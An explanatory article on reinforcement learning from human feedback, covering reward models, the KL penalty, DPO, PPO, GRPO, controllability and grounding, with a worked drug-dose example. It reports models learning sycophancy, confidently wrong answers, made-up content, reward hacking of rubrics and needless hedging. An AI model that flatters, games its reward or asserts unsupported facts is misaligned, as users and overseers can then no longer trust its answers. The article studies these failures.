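# Reinforcement learning from human feedback and the control and grounding of generative models

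## What do human feedback, controllability and grounding mean?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is a way of training a generative model (a program that produces text, images, speech or video) to produce outputs that people like. People compare outputs, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the generative model is then trained to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. Developers often hope that RLHF will also provide controllability and grounding. Controllability means that the model does what people tell it to do. Grounding means that its output agrees with something outside it, such as a document, the facts, or the knowledge of a profession. RLHF directly trains only for preference, so experiments are needed to find out how far it also improves controllability and grounding.

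### From predicting text to following instructions

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes how likely each possible next token is. The model writes a passage by repeatedly drawing a token according to these probabilities and adding it to the text. An image generator likewise makes some pictures more likely than others for a given prompt. Both kinds of model can be treated as a rule that assigns a probability to every possible output for a given prompt. Reinforcement-learning researchers call such a rule a policy and write it π.

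Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, adjusts the model until it predicts the next token well across a very large amount of text. In *Lecture 1* of a course on RLHF, Lambert puts the usual amount at 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more. The resulting base model, written π_base, has absorbed a lot of knowledge but has no particular tendency to answer questions. Lambert gives the example of a base model from Meta's Llama family that was given a sentence to continue about who was president of the United States in 2006. It correctly named George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona.

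In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, who then led OpenAI's research on making models do what people intend, gave a simpler example. When asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3, the company's base model at the time, might respond with similar requests, such as to explain gravity, relativity or the Big Bang. That is a sensible prediction, since such a request could easily appear in a list of similar ones on a web page, but it doesn't help the child. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) attributes the problem to the training objective. Predicting the next token of a web page is a different task from helping a user, and making the model bigger does not by itself make it more helpful.

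In supervised fine-tuning, people write example answers and the model is trained to imitate them, which teaches it to answer a question instead of extending it. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) lists several weaknesses of this method. The training objective doesn't distinguish between inventing a fact and choosing a different synonym. It also rewards the model for reproducing poor examples as well as good ones. And when the model writes its own text, it can drift into situations that the examples didn't cover.

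Feedback training uses people's judgments of outputs instead of example outputs. Labelers compare two or more outputs for the same prompt and pick the best. A reward model learns from these choices to give any output a score, r, which is high when people would probably approve. The policy then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, helps keep the policy near its starting point. The method relies on the idea that telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one, which Lambert lists among its core intuitions in *Preference Data*.

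Feedback training does not add much knowledge. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) described the process as one that "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, because it used less than 2% of the computing power and data of pretraining. Developers now spend far more on the later stages of training, but a comparison of answers still provides little information beyond which one a labeler preferred. If the base model never learned the dose of an obscure drug, labelers' preference for correct doses will not teach it that dose.

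The "human" in the name is also no longer always literal, since much of the feedback now comes from other AI models, as Lambert notes. Some of it consists of scores against a rubric, a written list of weighted criteria. Some requirements don't depend on anyone's preference. Lambert's example is a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence must start with the letter g. A few lines of code can check the letter, but a judge must still decide whether the poem is good. A reward based on a code check like this is called a checker reward.

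The method began with video games and simulated robots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) set out to train systems on goals that nobody can write down as a formula, such as scrambling an egg well. Contractors watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and chose the better one. Feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions was enough for Atari games and simulated locomotion, and about an hour of human time taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the method to text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, using 5,000 comparisons to change a model's style and 60,000 to teach it to summarise. Stiennon and colleagues then collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, and labelers came to prefer the model's summaries to the posters' own. In 2022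 Ouyang and colleagues extended the method from single tasks to the full range of requests from OpenAI's customers. Forty contractors wrote sample answers and ranked outputs to train InstructGPT, whose training method became the basis for ChatGPT's. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveys the same family of methods across all three media.

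### Whose control, and over what

Suppose a hospital runs an assistant built on such a model. A nurse gives it the manufacturer's leaflet for a drug and asks for the starting dose in under 60 words. Among the many replies the model could produce, take three:

- A: the dose in the leaflet.
- B: a different, wrong dose, in fluent prose with no hint of doubt.
- C: "I cannot tell."

Two parties have a say in which one comes back. The developer chose the training data, the labelers and the labelers' instructions, and so fixed how the model behaves by default, for everybody. The nurse controls one output, by wording the request. In symbols, the developer changes π and the user picks the prompt that goes into it. (The hospital sits awkwardly between them. It can write standing instructions that precede every conversation, but these still work through the prompt.)

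The distinction between the developer's control and the user's matters because the developer's control depends on the judgments of particular people. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure fits the model to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their labelers and themselves. The nurse was not part of that group, and her preferences can conflict with theirs, for example over length. The summarising models of Stiennon and colleagues learned to write longer summaries, and length explained about a third of the largest model's advantage over its supervised counterpart. If a model learns to write long answers by default, a user who wants 60 words has to work against that default. But training can also make a model follow word limits more closely, in which case the developer's control increases the user's. A claim that RLHF "improves control" is therefore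 incomplete unless it specifies whose control improves.

*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) uses control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering systems such as aircraft and robots, to study what it would take for a user like the nurse to have control at all. It treats a conversation as a system that the user steers with prompts, and points out that methods for controlling generation usually assume three things. The first is that the output is reachable, meaning that some prompt will produce, for example, an answer of under 60 words. The second is that it is reachable from any starting point, whether the conversation is new or already contains forty messages of ward notes. The third is that the output matches the value requested, so that a request for 40 words produces 40 and a request for 20 produces 20.

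An output can be reachable without being controllable. In a toy example from Cheng and colleagues, a conversation opens in one of four ways and the user then asks for a sentence of one to ten words. Sentences of two, three, five and eight words can each be obtained from three of the four openings. All four lengths are therefore reachable, but a user who wants one of them cannot get it from the remaining opening. Strict controllability requires that every opening work. Cheng and colleagues call the match between request and result calibration. Since that word commonly describes how well a model's confidence tracks its accuracy, the gap between the requested and delivered values is better called control error. When they tested small language models and image generators, control often failed even on simple tasks.

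Their framework needs something measurable in the output, such as a word count, a formality score or the number of cars in a picture. Replies A, B and C all pass the 60-word test, but measuring a reply alone can't show whether its dose is right, so someone has to check it against the leaflet.

### What an answer can be grounded in

Grounding is the connection between a model's output and something outside the model, and the kinds of grounding differ in what the output is checked against. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark for false or unsupported output, treats this reference source as the central point. Faithfulness is agreement with the leaflet, factuality is agreement with the world, whatever the leaflet contains, and domain grounding is agreement with the knowledge, terms and rules of pharmacy. A hallucination is a plausible statement that is false or that the source does not support.

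A reply can easily satisfy one of the three and fail another. If the manufacturer has since lowered the dose, reply A is faithful to an old leaflet but wrong about the drug. If the reply adds a correct warning about grapefruit juice that the leaflet omits, it is true but unfaithful; *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) notes that such additions are often accurate. If the leaflet is current and the reply quotes it exactly, the reply is faithful, and it is factual as a statement of the standard dose. But if the patient has failing kidneys, a professional would still reject the reply, because a pharmacist would have asked about that before naming any dose.

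Measurement has begun to follow these distinctions. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) tests models separately on answering from a given document, from their own memory, with a search tool and about images, although it also combines the results into one overall score. The terminology has not settled. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) sorts hallucinations into failures of factuality and failures of faithfulness, but *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) finds several overlapping schemes in use. *HAD* (2025) counts breaking an instruction about length or format as a failure of faithfulness. Under that scheme, a 75-word reply with the right dose is a hallucination, which seems a poor description because the dose is correct and the length is a failure of control.

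Philosophers use "grounding" in a deeper sense. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) distinguishes tying words to a knowledge base from anchoring them in the world, and examines how a model's internal representations come to be about anything. The hospital does not need to answer that question, but part of the distinction still applies, because a leaflet is more text. A reply that matches it is only as good as the trials and editing behind the leaflet.

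For images, the closest equivalents of faithfulness and factuality are matching the prompt and being physically possible. If the prompt asks for three white cups, the image should show three cups, all white, with shadows that fall away from the lamp and no cup sinking into the table. Control and faithfulness are nearly the same here, because an image prompt is usually both the instruction and the only source. Both can conflict with physical possibility, since people reasonably ask for pictures of impossible staircases.

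### Preferred, as instructed, true

Now put the three replies in front of a labeler who is working quickly and does not open the leaflet.

| Reply | As instructed? | True? | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the leaflet's dose | Yes | Yes, if the leaflet is current | Good |
| B: a confident wrong dose | In length and form, yes | No | As good as A |
| C: "I cannot tell" | Short enough, but no dose | Asserts nothing false about the drug | Worse than both |

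Ouyang and colleagues count following instructions among a user's explicit intentions and truthfulness among the implicit ones. Reply B follows all of the nurse's explicit instructions but isn't truthful, which she took for granted it would be. A careful labeler with the leaflet open would catch this, so how closely preferences match the truth depends a good deal on who is judging and what they can check.

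Two early experiments support this. Ziegler and colleagues told their labelers to penalise inaccuracy in summaries but gave no instruction against copying. The models became "smart copiers" that lifted whole sentences from the source, and the researchers suspected that some labelers were treating copied text as a quick sign of accuracy. When choosing among four summaries, researchers and labelers agreed 46% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Stiennon and colleagues then trained and supervised their labelers closely, and agreement on pairs of summaries reached 77%, slightly above the rate at which the researchers agreed with one another. They also collected separate ratings of accuracy, meaning faithfulness to the post, and their models beat the supervised models on both accuracy and overall quality. However, anyone can check a summary against a short Reddit post, while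 checking whether a drug dose is correct takes a pharmacist's knowledge.

Even a careful labeler only picks the best of the answers shown. Lambert points out that this answer is often not correct, and that every answer in a comparison may be wrong. If two answers both give the wrong dose, the labeler will still pick one, perhaps because it is more tidily written, and the reward model will learn from that choice.

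Reply C should lose when the leaflet gives the dose. But if the leaflet covers only adults and the patient is a child, reply A is no longer possible, and the right response is to decline to answer, which researchers call abstention. A reward model that learned from the adult cases to prefer a definite dose over "I cannot tell" will push the policy towards reply B, unless its labelers also saw cases like this one.

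## How does human feedback change what a language model says?

Suppose the labelers in the hospital example prefer reply B, the confident wrong dose, by a modest margin. For an idealised version of the training, we can calculate how much more often the trained model will write that reply from the base model's probabilities, the labelers' choices and one number for how strongly the training favours preferred replies. The same calculation explains why feedback changes some behaviours a lot and others hardly at all.

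### Collecting the comparisons

Labelers usually compare answers that the model wrote after supervised fine-tuning and mark their preference on a scale. Lambert describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work that has no midpoint and so forces a choice. Anthropic's team, like others, then reduced the ratings to a choice of one answer over the other before training the reward model, which discarded the strength of each preference.

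Models differ in how they write, and a reward model is most reliable on the kind of answer it was trained on, so developers try to collect comparisons of answers from the model they are training or a closely related one. As the model changes, the comparisons become outdated and developers need new ones. Meta collected the comparisons for its Llama 2 model in 14 stages.

Labelers also bring habits not covered by their instructions. Lambert's list includes judging an answer by its opening and preferring longer answers and certain kinds of formatting. The reward model can't separate these habits from the judgments the developer wanted.

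### Turning choices into scores

To get from choices to numbers, most developers use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every answer y has a score r(y), and that the gap between two scores sets how often people will choose one answer over the other:

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The function σ turns the gap between two answers' scores into the probability that a labeler picks one over the other. If the scores are equal, labelers pick each answer half the time. They pick the higher-scoring answer 62% of the time when the gap is 0.5, 73% when it is 1, and 82% when it is 1.5. So if the right dose (A) scores 1.0, the wrong dose (B) scores 1.5 and "I cannot tell" (C) scores 0, then 62 labelers in 100 would pick the wrong dose over the right one, and 73 would pick the right dose over "I cannot tell".

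Nobody writes these scores down. The reward model, which is typically a copy of the language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number, has to find them. For each comparison, training reduces the loss

−log σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l))

where y_w is the answer that won and y_l the one that lost. If the reward model scores two answers equally, the loss is 0.69. If it puts the winner 0.5 ahead, the loss falls to 0.47, and if it puts the winner 0.5 behind, the loss rises to 0.97. When 62 labelers in 100 choose B and 38 choose A, the average loss is smallest at a gap of log(62/38), or about 0.49. The gap in reward is thus the logarithm of the odds that people prefer one answer to the other.

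A reward model predicts which of two answers people will prefer from the difference between their scores. Adding ten to every score changes no prediction, so Ouyang and colleagues shifted their reward model's scores to make the labelers' own example answers average zero.

A reward of this kind measures how many people would choose an answer, not how much the choice matters. If one labeler in ten notices a tenfold error in a dose, and one in ten notices a misplaced comma, the reward model will learn about the same penalty for both. The formula also assumes that all answers lie on a single scale of quality, although labelers with different tastes may rank them in different orders.

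### Reward against distance

With a reward model in hand, the obvious next step would be to make the model write whatever scores highest. For the nurse's question, that means reply B every time. The KL penalty prevents this by charging the policy for moving away from the base model. (In practice the "base" here is usually the model after supervised fine-tuning, and that model supplies π_base.) The training objective is to find the policy π that maximises

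E[r] − (1/β)·KL(π, π_base)

E[r] is the average score of the answers that the policy writes. KL(π, π_base) is the average, over those same answers, of log(π(y)/π_base(y)), so it grows as the policy makes answers much more likely than they were under π_base. The number β sets the weight of the reward relative to the KL term, so a large β lets the policy move further from π_base to raise its score. Many papers, including Ouyang and colleagues', put β in front of the KL term instead, so their β is the reciprocal of the one used here.

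Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give two reasons for the penalty in *Direct Preference Optimization*. It limits over-optimisation by keeping the policy to the kinds of answer on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto one high-scoring answer.

The hospital example shows the trade-off between scoring well and staying close to the base model. Suppose the base model writes A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, and β is 1. A policy that matches the base model scores 0.95 on average and incurs no penalty. A policy that always writes B scores 1.5 but incurs a penalty of 1.20 for its distance from the base model, leaving 0.30. The best policy lies between these two.

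A short derivation finds it. Take the candidate

π*(y) = π_base(y)·exp(β·r(y)) / Z

where Z is the sum of π_base(y)·exp(β·r(y)) over all possible answers and makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = (1/β)·[log(π*(y)/π_base(y)) + log Z]. Now put this expression in place of r in the objective. The π_base terms cancel, and for any policy π the objective becomes

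(1/β)·log Z − (1/β)·KL(π, π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is largest when π is π*. In the hospital example, the objective is 1.07 at π*, compared with 0.95 if the original model is left unchanged.

The ideal policy multiplies each answer's old probability by exp(β·r), where r is the answer's reward and β sets how strongly the reward counts, then rescales the results to sum to one. In the ideal case, feedback training therefore changes only the probabilities of answers the model could already have written.

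### The nurse's question, worked through

The table gives the ideal policy's probabilities for the three replies. A always scores 1.0 and C always scores 0.

| Reply | Base model | B scores 1.5, β = 1 | B scores 1.5, β = 2 | B scores 0.5, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the leaflet's dose | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.66 |
| B: a confident wrong dose | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| C: "I cannot tell" | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

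The two columns with β = 1 differ only in whether 62 or 38 labelers in 100 prefer B to A. That small shift in opinion, about what one would expect if a few labelers decided to open the leaflet, determines whether the wrong answer becomes half again as common or loses a fifth of its share. Raising β makes the outcome depend more on the labelers' preferences. The odds of B against A are the base model's odds multiplied by a factor, the labelers' odds raised to the power β, so doubling β squares that factor.

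An answer gains probability only if its weight, exp(β·r), is above the average weight Z. When reply B scores 1.5 and β = 1, the average is 2.90 and reply A's weight is 2.72, so A's probability falls from 0.50 to 0.47 even though labelers like it. Reply C loses probability in every column, including the one where the labelers rank the right dose first.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version of this. Training makes a behaviour more common when, among the base model's own answers, that behaviour tends to occur with high values of exp(β·r). Their formula also multiplies the base model's probability of the behaviour by its probability of doing otherwise. That product is close to zero when the base model is nearly certain, so feedback changes little. If the base model wrote the wrong dose only 1% of the time, the same labelers and the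 same β = 1 would raise that rate to just under 2%. Good knowledge from pretraining protects the nurse better than modestly better labelers would.

The protection can also prevent useful changes. If the base model gives an answer zero probability, no finite reward can raise it. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar limit in practice. In simplified experiments with checker rewards, training succeeded only if the base model already gave enough probability to the desired behaviour.

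### What real training only approximates

Developers don't compute π* directly, because finding Z would require adding up the weights of every possible answer, and there are far too many. They train on a sample instead, so training does not directly change the probability of an answer that never appears in the sample, whatever its score would have been. Ouyang and colleagues sampled 256,000 answers to about 31,000 prompts, or roughly eight per prompt. In eight tries, an answer with a probability of 30% will usually appear two or three times, while one with a probability of one in a thousand will almost never appear.

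Training also stops early. Ouyang and colleagues multiplied their KL term by 0.02, which is β = 50 in the notation used here. At that value, the formula predicts that the model will choose B over A by odds of more than forty billion to one. Real models don't reach such odds because they are trained with a limited number of small updates. The penalty still affects answer quality. When the team varied its coefficient, people rated the answers poorly at both 0 (no penalty) and 2, and the best results came at 0.01 to 0.02.

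The formula also treats each prompt on its own, whereas a neural network uses the same parameters for all of them. Rewarding a confident dose for one drug will probably make the model more confident about other drugs. This spillover is often what developers want. More than 96% of InstructGPT's training data was English, yet the model learned to follow instructions in French, and to answer questions about computer code. (It sometimes obeyed a French instruction in English.)

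### Four routes to the same target

Developers have several ways to approach π*, and the choice depends largely on what they have available.

**Proximal policy optimisation (PPO)** was used to train InstructGPT. For each answer the policy writes, PPO subtracts a penalty of (1/β)·log(π(y)/π_base(y)) from the reward model's score. Another network, the value function, predicts the score. Training makes an answer's tokens more likely if it scores higher than predicted and less likely if it scores lower. PPO also limits how much a single update can change a token's probability, so that one lucky answer can't ruin the model. Shapira and colleagues describe PPO as approximating the ideal policy, provided that training runs close to convergence and the network is flexible enough. The method is demanding because the developer needs the policy, a frozen copy of the base model, a reward model and a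 value function, and has to generate fresh answers throughout training.

**Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO)**, which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced, removes the value function. The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and training compares each score with the group's average. Ten replies to the nurse in the base model's proportions would be five of A, three of B and two of C, with an average score of 0.95. B is 0.55 above that average, A is 0.05 above and C is 0.95 below, so the update strongly favours B, barely affects A and suppresses C. GRPO can use any source of reward, including a checker that returns only 1 or 0, but the scores in a group must differ. If all ten answers are wrong and the checker gives each of them zero, none is above average and the model learns nothing, a problem Clay and colleagues describe. The original version keeps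 a KL penalty, which developers can weaken or switch off.

**Direct preference optimisation (DPO)** does without the reward model. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the formula for the ideal policy works in reverse. If π is ideal for some reward, then that reward must be (1/β)·log(π(y)/π_base(y)) plus a constant that is the same for every answer to the prompt. Bradley–Terry uses only differences between rewards, so the constant drops out. They put the expression into the reward model's loss and obtained a loss for the policy itself:

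−log σ( (1/β)·[ log(π(y_w)/π_base(y_w)) − log(π(y_l)/π_base(y_l)) ] )

The two approaches agree in the hospital example. At β = 1, the ideal policy multiplies B's probability by 1.54 and A's by 0.94. The logarithms of those factors differ by 0.5, and σ(0.5) is 62%, the share of labelers who preferred B.

DPO trains the base model on a fixed set of comparisons, using ordinary supervised training. Each comparison counts for more when the policy ranks the two answers the wrong way round; without that weighting, Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate into poor text. On models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat PPO at summarising and at single replies in a dialogue, and was better at controlling whether a text sounded positive. Its weakness is that it can learn only from answers that somebody has already compared, and those comparisons describe the policy's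 current outputs less well as the policy moves away from the model that wrote the answers. If a model other than the base model wrote them, Rafailov and colleagues advise first fine-tuning the base model on the winning answers.

**Best-of-N selection** has the base model write N answers, scores them with a reward model, and shows the user the top one, without further training. Shapira and colleagues show that this also reweights the base model's answers, and that their formula for the reweighting is exact. The weight depends on an answer's rank, so the size of its lead doesn't matter. If B scores highest by any amount, the user sees it whenever it appears among the N answers. With N = 4, that happens 76% of the time, which is worse for the nurse than training at β = 2. If A scores highest, the user sees A 94% of the time. The developer needs only a reward model, but must generate N answers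 to every question.

All four methods train a model to get high reward without moving too far from the base model. None of them corrects errors in the reward. If 62 of 100 labelers prefer an answer with the wrong dose, a better algorithm will train the model more efficiently to give the wrong dose.

### The founding experiment

Ouyang and colleagues' InstructGPT experiment tested this procedure on a large, general-purpose model, using forty contractors hired through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a data-labeling company. OpenAI chose people who were good at spotting sensitive content and whose rankings agreed with the researchers'. Of the 19 who answered a survey, three quarters were under 35 and almost nine in ten had a university degree; 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American.

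Supervised fine-tuning used about 13,000 prompts with example answers. For another 33,000 prompts, a labeler ranked between four and nine answers, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. The labelers agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, and a second group, whose choices were never used in training, agreed on 77.3%. The reward model correctly predicted 72.4% of choices by labelers it had learned from and 69.6% of choices by labelers it hadn't. It predicted a labeler's choices about as well as another labeler would, so there may not have been much room for improvement. Most comparisons had only one labeler, so the data often couldn't show where people disagreed.

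Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3, which has the same 175 billion parameters, 85% of the time. They still preferred it 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given a carefully written prompt with examples. They also preferred a version of InstructGPT with only 1.3 billion parameters to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The test somewhat favored InstructGPT, since most of the prompts came from customers already using earlier InstructGPT models, but the result held on prompts written for GPT-3. A second group of labelers preferred InstructGPT about as strongly as the first, though both groups came from the same agencies.

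InstructGPT also followed explicit constraints more often, such as a request for an answer in two paragraphs or less. About a quarter of the reward model's training prompts contained such a constraint, so labelers had many chances to reward following one. The model still struggled to satisfy several constraints at once, such as listing ten films made in the 1930s and set in France, and to write a summary with a given number of sentences. It also hedged unnecessarily. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict it and listed several possibilities. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the model hedged because they had asked labelers to reward humility.

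On grounding, the headline result compares InstructGPT with GPT-3. In tasks where the answer should contain only what is in the input, such as summarising a text or answering questions about it, labelers marked whether the output made something up. GPT-3 did so 41% of the time and InstructGPT 21%. That looks like a clear success for human feedback. But a table in OpenAI's announcement also includes the model after supervised fine-tuning and before any reinforcement learning:

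| | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning only | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up content on tasks with the answer in the input (lower is better) | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| Score on TruthfulQA (higher is better) | 0.224 | 0.206 | 0.413 |

These figures combine models of different sizes, which may be why InstructGPT's rate is a little lower here than in the paper's text. The supervised model made things up less than half as often as the RLHF model. Training the model to imitate people's answers made it more faithful, and training it on their preferences then undid part of that improvement. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, supervised training had no effect on the score, while RLHF nearly doubled it.

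Nobody tested why preference training made the model less faithful, but there are two plausible causes. The contractors' example answers were short, with a median of 18 tokens, and a model that imitates them has less room to invent anything. The labelers' priorities may also have mattered. They were told to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness while producing the training data, and OpenAI reversed the order only for the final evaluation. During training, labelers could easily have preferred a fuller answer with an invented detail.

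Even under the evaluation rules, labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to its supervised version 73% of the time. Only about 12% of the test prompts were tasks with the answer in the input, so the preference mostly reflects other kinds of request. Still, choosing between the two models by overall preference would have meant picking InstructGPT, which made up more information.

Training with human feedback also made the model worse at reading comprehension. On SQuADv2, a test of answering questions from a paragraph, the largest GPT-3 scored 64.3 without examples in its prompt. PPO alone cut that to 43.7. The researchers brought the score back up to 59.9 by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning, and they called this version InstructGPT. Raising the KL penalty to 100 times its usual value on the 1.3-billion-parameter model didn't restore the scores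 on SQuADv2 and a similar test. The penalty measures distance only on the prompts used in training, which may be why it did so little to preserve the model's abilities on other text.

### Who does the judging now

In 2022 nearly every reward in this process began with a person comparing answers. AI systems now do much of that work. In *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) divide rewards first into those that people provide and those that AI systems generate. Lambert, in *Lecture 7* of the RLHF course, dates the change to models about as capable as GPT-4, which were reliable enough to supervise other models, unlike Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. AI feedback is also cheaper and much faster to collect, so groups that couldn't afford human labelers could run experiments.

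The simplest form of AI feedback is an AI judge that compares two answers as a human labeler would. Its preferences can go into the same dataset and train the same reward model as human preferences. AI judges are inconsistent and biased towards their own writing. According to Manning, the publisher of Lambert's book, developers who combine human and AI feedback send hard or sensitive cases to people and use AI for large volumes of comparisons.

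Developers can also write down the principles they want a model to follow. In Constitutional AI, a model criticises answers using these principles, and the resulting preferences are used in RLHF. Anthropic, which developed the method, published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and uses it in training. The new version mostly explains why Claude should behave in certain ways, whereas the earlier one listed standalone principles. People contribute their judgment by writing the document, which can then influence any number of comparisons that no person sees.

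A rubric is a set of written criteria specific to one prompt. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual setup, in which criteria for what the answer should do have positive weights and criteria for what it should avoid have negative weights. A judge model decides which criteria an answer meets, and a program combines these verdicts into a reward between 0 and 1, which GRPO can use.

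A rubric for the nurse's question might give 6 points for stating the leaflet's dose, 2 for naming the leaflet as the source and 2 for staying under 60 words, and subtract 6 for stating any other dose. Reply A, which doesn't name its source, gets 8 points, B gets −4 and C gets 2. Rescaled from 0 to 1, these scores become 0.88, 0.13 and 0.50. At β = 2, the ideal policy would write B only 10% of the time, compared with 61% under the preferences of the labelers who favored it.

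The improvement depends on the judge's accuracy. If the judge misreads the leaflet and credits B with the right dose, B scores as well as A and rises to 34%. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes this dependence as the drawback of extending rewards beyond questions with checkable answers. Whoever writes the rubric must also know what to include, so specialised fields often call on experts to write rubrics.

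Rubrics can predict human preferences well. *Open Rubric System* (2026) describes an AI judge that adapts its criteria to each pair of answers. Averaged over four benchmarks of agreement with human preferences, it scored 89.4, against 84.3 for the best openly available reward model that outputs a single number. Models trained with it as the reward averaged 71.3 on public evaluations, compared with 68.4 for models trained with ordinary reward models, a smaller advantage. People may no longer label most of the training data, but developers still evaluate AI judges by how well they agree with human choices.

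With checker rewards, a program judges each answer without relying on human preferences, by comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution or running code against its tests. *Beyond Score Prediction* (2026), which trains models to give feedback on essays, credits DeepSeek's R1 model with showing how well such rewards improve reasoning, but considers a single right-or-wrong rule too coarse for judging that feedback. Even where a checker works, someone has to decide what else to reward, such as style or length, and by how much.

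In the hospital, a checker could test the dose as well as the word count if someone had first copied the correct figure from the leaflet for every training question. People would then contribute a list of correct doses, which is a better source of truth than a vote between replies but takes more work to prepare.

People still do a good deal of the work, though less of it is choosing between two answers. They write prompts, principles, rubrics and answer keys, and they handle the hardest tasks. Users also judge replies when an application asks which of two is better or offers a thumbs-up button. Such feedback contributed to the flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

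Companies mostly keep secret how much of a model's preference data comes from humans and how much from AI, and Lambert writes that the balance in the latest models is unknown. As of 2026, no open model had come with all of its human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. The largest recent collections of human preferences that developers have released for training models are NVIDIA's HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference.

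Buyers seldom publish the human feedback data they purchase, partly because default contract terms often forbid it. Cost is another reason. A smaller purchase costs about $500,000 and arrives in weekly batches over about six weeks, and buyers often discard a larger share of the early batches because of poor quality. The instructions given to labelers are also seldom public. Lambert cites the document OpenAI released for InstructGPT as an example of such instructions.

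## How much control over a language model's answers does it give?

Much of the evidence on control over language models comes from instructions like a nurse's request for an answer in under 60 words, because a few lines of code can check thousands of answers in the same way every time.

### Instructions that a program can check

The best-known test is IFEval, published in 2023. According to *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026), it has about 540 prompts and 25 types of constraint on things like length, capital letters and layout. For each type, a short Python function returns a pass or a fail, and a model's score is the share of prompts (or of individual constraints) that it passes.

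IFEval soon became too easy. As Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) report in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, many models score above 80%, including some with only 2 billion parameters. They suspected that the models had mostly learned those 25 constraints, so they wrote 58 new ones and attached them to 300 real user prompts that had never been public. One constraint asks for two statements to every question, and another for every Nth word to be in French. On this test, called IFBench, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50%. (IFBench also has a "loose" score, for which the checker first strips the opening and closing lines and some formatting, so that a polite preamble doesn't cost a model the point.)

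Scores have risen a lot since then. On 2 December 2026 MiniMax M3 had the best IFBench score, 82.9%, followed by Nemotron 3 Ultra at 81.4% and Qwen3.7 Max at 80.5%, according to Price Per Token (2026), which republishes data from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. The average over 242 models was 50%.

Control weakens as the number of instructions grows. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) found this using about 4,500 test prompts per model, on models including GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.7 Opus. Some of its scores are hard to interpret. Gemini 3.1 Pro met only 42% of the individual constraints, but it marked off its final answer in the required way less than half the time. When it didn't, the checker graded its reasoning instead.

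Models also struggle with long conversations. Scale AI's MultiChallenge tests whether a model still follows an instruction from earlier in a conversation, remembers what the user said, stays consistent with itself and edits the right version of a text. Gupta and Siegel (2026) report in *MultiChallenge Update* that the best model in March 2026, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 65.67. Models had improved most at remembering and at keeping to instructions, and least at consistency and editing.

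Users also have to overcome the model's habits, as the nurse does when she wants a short answer from a model that learned to write long ones. *Harness-IF* (2026) measured this in 12 coding agents by separately scoring the rules that went against each agent's defaults. All 12 did worse on those rules, by 5.8 points on average. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of them, followed 85.9% of all rules and 78.6% of those that opposed its defaults.

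### What checker rewards add

Pyatkin and colleagues also tested ways to train for this kind of control. They used Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, whose developers had released versions from successive stages of training. The last column shows results on AlpacaEval, in which an AI judge rates answers to ordinary requests.

| Tülu 3 after | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
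| Supervised fine-tuning | 72.8 | 20.7 | 12.4 |
| Preference training with DPO | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Checker rewards on top | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |

Preference training made the model slightly better at following instructions and its answers much better liked. Training with checker rewards then improved instruction following much more, especially on constraints about individual words, where the pass rate rose from 7% to 48%. It also reversed more than half of the gain from preference training on ordinary requests.

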